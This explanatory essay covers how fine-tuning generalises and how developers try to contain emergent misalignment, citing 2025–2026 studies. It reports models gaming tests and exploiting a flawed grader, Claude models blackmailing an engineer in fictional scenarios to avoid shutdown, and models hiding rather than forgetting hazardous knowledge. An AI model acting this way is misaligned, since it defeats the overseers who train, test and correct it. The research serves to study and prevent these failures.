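Without the penalty, training favours the general lesson. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) reports that Soligo's team showed this by measuring efficiency and stability. A solution is efficient if a small change to the parameters greatly reduces the training error, and stable if small disturbances to the parameters barely worsen its performance.

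Both properties resemble a prior that favours the general lesson. Suppose, for illustration, that the general lesson requires a parameter change of length 2 and the narrow lesson one of length 3. A regulariser R equal to the squared length would penalise them by 4 and 9. The corresponding prior, proportional to e^(−R), favours the general lesson by a factor of e^5, or about 148. A stable solution also occupies a larger region of parameter space, so random sampling near the original model would find it more often.

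This is a preference bias, because the network can represent both lessons. The medical examples don't show how the model should answer questions where the two lessons lead to different answers. The KL penalty overcomes the bias by adding this information.

Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without such a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available language model, on risky financial advice, and varied the schedule that sets the size of each training step. A schedule that found the narrower solution would have produced both low training error and good behaviour on other subjects. Some runs appeared to behave up to 19 points better (out of 100) than runs with higher training error when tested on only 24 questions, but the largest such difference was about 4 points with 200 or more questions. They tested only one model and one dataset, and the different schedules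 may all have led to the same solution.

The original model also partly determined where the misalignment appeared. Its activations on each test question, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation in the scores of the fine-tuned model's answers.

### Keeping a lesson in its context

A developer may also want a model to show a behaviour only under a particular system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the user's message. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention goblins or to write code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Every training example used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". They then measured how often the trained behaviour appeared under that prompt and under others, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty applied only to answers the model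 gave without a system prompt.

| Model and behaviour | Training prompt, no penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, gaming tests | 69.0% | 69.5% | 74.2% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gaming tests | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 24.5% |

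The penalty reduced the behaviour's spread even to prompts that the penalty had never covered, so the developer did not have to list every context that needed protection. But the behaviour still appeared under other prompts in 4.5% to 24.5% of cases, so the penalty did not completely prevent the model from generalising it.

Zhao's team explain these results by supposing that a model's default persona, its usual way of behaving, also influences how it behaves in more specific roles. Training in a context close to the default would then change the shared persona and spread the lesson to other roles, while training in an unusual role would mostly change that role. Across 120 fine-tuned models, lessons stayed narrower when the training prompt produced activations further from the default, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

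Stopping training early is a simpler change that sometimes helps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, a 2026 paper on emergent misalignment, reports that it prevented broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, because they learned the coding task before misalignment appeared. In models trained on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

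The choice of which layers to train also affects how far a behaviour generalises. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly a trained behaviour appears in its own domain and in another, using a transformed scale on which the relationship is close to a straight line. Each unit of the behaviour in the training domain came with 0.63 units elsewhere when the researchers trained only the bottom three layers, and 0.37 when they trained only the top three. When they trained all layers, this slope stayed about the same for a given pair of domains across model sizes, common training settings and types of regularisation. Those factors may therefore affect how strongly a model learns a behaviour more than how far the behaviour spreads.

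### Broad inferences from harmless data

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly even when every training example is harmless. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (Betley, Cocola et al., 2025) gives several cases. In one, a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to behave in unrelated conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. "Use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" both fit the training answers, but only the second affects what the model should say about recent inventions.

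Other researchers have found similar results. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a model that expressed German nationalism unprompted after training on place names, although the data contained no nationalist text. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) reports emergent misalignment in models trained to express unusual tastes in art, music and literature, but not in models trained to express popular tastes. A filter for harmful examples would therefore not have removed the data that caused this behavior.

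A possible explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of author and character from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning shifts its implicit weights among them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this idea by identifying a small set of directions associated with a misaligned persona and removing them from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning. Broad misalignment fell to 0.0%, compared with 27.5% when the researchers removed the same number of random directions. Adding the persona directions to an untouched model made it broadly misaligned. This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something the model had already learned, although a different model might represent it in other directions.

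The effect also occurs in reward models, the networks that score another model's answers during its training. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer in each pair marked as better. The reward model also came to prefer harmful answers in seven other domains. A language model trained with it could learn the same broad preference.

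Researchers still find it hard to predict the side effects of training a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) increased each of 24 traits in three models and measured the effect on the other traits. The average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. Some side effects were unwelcome. For example, fine-tuning models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

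The best predictor of the side effects of fine-tuning a model was the result of the same fine-tuning on other models, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, based on descriptions of the experiment without its results, reached only about 0.35. The models therefore shared much of their inductive bias, but a developer would learn more about that bias by running the experiment on another model than by asking an AI system to predict the results.

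### Building in a symmetry

A network's architecture can rule out a hypothesis completely. Suppose every cat in the training photographs is on the left and every dog is on the right. Labeling the animals by species and labeling them by position then fit the training data equally well. If the architecture guarantees the same output when a picture shifts sideways, the network cannot compute the position rule with any setting of its parameters.

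One way to build in a symmetry is to average a network's outputs over all the transformations that should make no difference. For two inputs whose order should not matter:

f(a, b) = ½[h(a, b) + h(b, a)]

A neural network f can be designed so that swapping its two inputs never changes its output. Whatever it learns, f(3, 5) equals f(5, 3). Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same parameters at every position, so a feature produces the same response wherever it appears. In practice, image networks have this symmetry only approximately, because the edges of the picture and changes of resolution disturb it.

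Symmetry can rule out a huge number of hypotheses. If the order of seven binary inputs cannot matter, the output can depend only on how many of them are ones. That number ranges from zero to seven, so only 2^8, or 256, of the 2^128 possible yes-or-no functions remain. Eight well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one.

The exclusion survives further training because gradient descent changes only the parameters, and the symmetry holds for all parameter values. But no amount of data can restore a hypothesis that has zero weight. For example, a digit classifier whose output doesn't change when the image is rotated can never learn to distinguish a 6 from a 9.

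Developers often use a weaker method, training an ordinary network on shifted or rotated copies of its examples. This encourages the network to ignore position or rotation, but it could still learn to use them if later training rewarded that.

Designers can build a symmetry into a network only if they can write down the transformation exactly, as they can for shifting a photograph's pixels. They have no formula for turning a medical conversation into an equivalent one about finance, so they cannot use this method to exclude the hypothesis "be harmful in general".

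### Starting from a chosen prior

When designers can describe a prior but not build it into an architecture, they can try to train it into the network's starting parameters. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths did this in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2025). They chose a prior over artificial languages and drew many languages from it. They then adjusted a network's starting parameters so that it would learn any of these languages well after brief training on a few examples. This method is called meta-learning, which means training a network across many tasks so that it learns new ones quickly.

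The resulting network could learn formal linguistic patterns from little data, as a Bayesian learner with that prior would. It could also learn aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences, which would be hard for an explicit Bayesian model because it would need so much computation.

A model with a single parameter shows how a starting point can act as a prior. Suppose each task is to estimate an unknown number from one noisy measurement, x. The numbers are normally distributed with mean 10 and variance 1, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The best Bayesian estimate is (10 + x)/2. A model whose parameter starts at 10 and moves halfway towards x gives the same estimate. For example, if x is 14, both give 12.

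If training continues on the same measurement, the model's next estimates are 13 and 13.5, and they eventually approach 14. By then the starting point no longer matters, although the Bayesian estimate is still 12. In this example, the distilled prior works only when training is short, and it does not rule out any hypothesis.

Continued training does not necessarily erase a large network's starting point completely, because many parameter settings may fit the data. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses when pretraining continues to affect what a network learns later. In its simplified model, fine-tuning that relied heavily on pretraining did best when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks depended on exactly the same input dimensions, while fine-tuning that relied on it less did best when the tasks had none in common. A prior chosen through pretraining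 can therefore hurt performance if the later task does not suit it.

The mix of examples in pretraining can also make later corrections easier. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) found that fine-tuning worked better after an imbalanced pretraining curriculum than after a balanced one, in experiments with artificial sentences labelled aligned or misaligned.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

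Inoculation prompting changes what a training example implies about the model. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that requests an unwanted trait, then removes it before people use the model.

In one of Tan's experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. The researchers wanted GPT-4.1 to learn only the capitals, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples. When tested without the instruction, the model almost always answered new questions in English and still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction to capitalise, the model learned Spanish without the capitals.

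The same method greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, reward hacking or unusual tastes. The prompt described the model as a malicious, evil assistant. The models gave misaligned answers less often but still learned the narrow behaviour in each case.

The team suggest that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. Bayes' rule gives a similar result. Suppose the prior odds are 10,000 to 1 against the assistant being malicious. If a malicious assistant would give each bad training answer with probability 0.9, and a helpful assistant with probability 0.01, each example multiplies the odds of malice by 90. Three examples are enough to make the odds favour malice by about 73 to 1.

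Now suppose the prompt asks for bad answers, and a helpful assistant would comply with probability 0.6. Each example multiplies the odds of malice by only 1.5. After three examples, the odds are still almost 3,000 to 1 against malice, but after 23, malice would be the more probable explanation. If a helpful assistant would comply with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and no number of examples would change the odds. Real networks need not update this way, but the calculation shows why a prompt that elicits the trait more strongly should work better.

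Nevan Wichers and colleagues also found this pattern in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), and suggest testing prompts on the original model before training on them. Finding a prompt that elicits the behavior can be hard when the model refuses harmful requests. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to elicit emergent misalignment often failed, and that asking the model to play a villainous adviser worked better.

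Tan and colleagues also tested whether a recently learned association can make a prompt work as an inoculation. They first trained a model to speak Spanish when told "You are Bob". That sentence then inoculated the model against Spanish, which it had not done before. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect, so learned associations are an incomplete explanation.

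Inoculation does not rule out the trait, since some system prompts, including one that only mentioned writing code, could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. The models may still have learned to express the trait in certain contexts.

Inoculation was also less reliable in reinforcement learning. Zhao's team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted a solution if the model supplied its own meaningless test. After ordinary training, the model exploited this flaw in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt forbade it. With inoculation, it still did so in 23% to 45%. A KL penalty on answers given without a system prompt reduced the rate to at most 0.2% and kept most of the improvement in correct solutions.

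In this setting, a model learns to exploit the grader only if it first tries the exploit and receives a reward. The penalty made such attempts rare, but the model could still represent the exploit, and later training without the penalty would remove this protection.

### Teaching reasons as well as examples

A developer can also try to make good examples more informative, instead of explaining away bad ones. Anthropic tested this after finding that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. This only reduced its misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%.

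They then generated new answers using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The actions were still good, but the answers now contained more discussion of the reasons for them. Training on these answers reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

A refusal to blackmail someone, given without reasons, fits both "avoid this kind of trap" and "act honestly". An explanation based on honesty is more probable under the second hypothesis. Including reasons can therefore change the likelihood ratio between two lessons that fit the actions equally well. This does not require a different prior, but the model still needs to connect the stated reasons with its later actions.

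The most efficient training data in the study were quite unlike the tests. They were conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, without having to act itself. Training on three million tokens (words or parts of words) of these conversations reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit.

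Answer quality mattered a great deal. Kutasov's team had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have changed the tone and detail of the answers as well as their reasons, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons. But it is good evidence that a model can learn very different things from two sets of examples that both show acceptable actions.

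The team also tried to change the model's predictions about how AI systems in general behave. They suspected that Claude treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on patterns learned from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a different name. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In Bayesian terms, these documents change the model's prior before later training.

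None of these methods rules out blackmail. The blackmail rate was still 19% after training on the documents, and even a rate of zero would apply only to the situations tested. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### Whether a trained preference lasts

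Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the effect of the documents survived reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a smaller Claude model on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, and the versions that had seen the documents kept their advantage. This training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents, so it was an easier test than training that rewarded the opposite. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its rewards if its training tasks encouraged that.

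Harmful behavior learned through fine-tuning can survive further training too. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), harmful fine-tuning gave a system that handles images and text a misalignment score of 70.71. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different domain reduced the score to 40.79. These examples demonstrated good behavior but did not identify the situations where the harmful training had applied.

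A model may retain what it learned even when the behaviour disappears from tests. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In Bayesian terms, hidden knowledge is like a hypothesis with a low weight that new evidence or a suitable prompt could raise again.

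Earlier training can also change how widely a model applies a behaviour it learns later. When Zhao's team trained a model to mention goblins under an unusual prompt, it did so on average 63.5 percentage points more often under that prompt than under others. When they first trained the same behaviour without a system prompt, the difference after the second stage was only 4.8 points. Prior goblin training also made later training in flattery spread more widely, reducing the difference from 20.7 points to 7.4. A developer who measures a model's inductive bias before one round of training may therefore need to measure it again before the next.

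Anthropic's own researchers question whether good lessons spread as easily as bad ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results on ethical advice, which took many attempts to find, and with the first experiment in *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on thousands of good examples had little effect on behaviour in very similar tests.

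Results are more encouraging for well-defined problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods for ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each problem already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress and discard methods that failed. Lindsey's concern is harder to address this way, because a developer may not know in advance which contexts a lesson has failed to generalize to.

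### Letting people choose the prior

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020), a companion to *Better priors as a safety problem*, proposes a way to rely less on how a network generalises. People would use their judgement to choose between explanations, and a network would only imitate the predictions that follow from the chosen one.

Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows wolves in snow and huskies on grass. A network might learn to recognise snow. In Christiano's method, an optimiser searches for a text, Z, that helps people predict the labels and that they also find plausible. It looks for the text with the highest value of:

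log P(Z) + Σ log P(label | photograph, Z)

People supply both probabilities. P(Z) is how plausible they find the text before seeing the labels, and the second term measures how well they predict the labels after reading it. Suppose one text describes the shapes of the two animals and another states that animals in snow are wolves. If people predict the labels equally well after reading either text but find the first 1,000 times more plausible, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first.

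People then use the chosen text to label some new photographs, including huskies in snow, and a network learns to imitate their labels. The network only has to generalise to more photographs of the same kind, and does not have to infer what the original labels meant.

This is a preference bias, so data can still overturn it if the texts do not predict equally well. If people gave each correct label a probability of 0.99 using the text about snow and 0.97 using the text about shapes, 339 photographs would be enough to outweigh the 1,000 to 1 prior. The preference also belongs to the procedure, so a developer who later fine-tuned the network on the original photographs would again be relying on the network's own inductive bias.

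The method is much harder to apply when the explanation is too large for anyone to read. Christiano suggested that a second network could represent the text and answer questions about it, with other AI systems helping people to evaluate the answers. People would need assurance that these systems were not misleading them. The optimiser could also find a text that people rate as plausible because it is persuasive. In the magic box example, people would have to notice whether a long account of the agent's reward referred to the number on the box or the number in the camera's image, though both accounts predicted every reward in the data.
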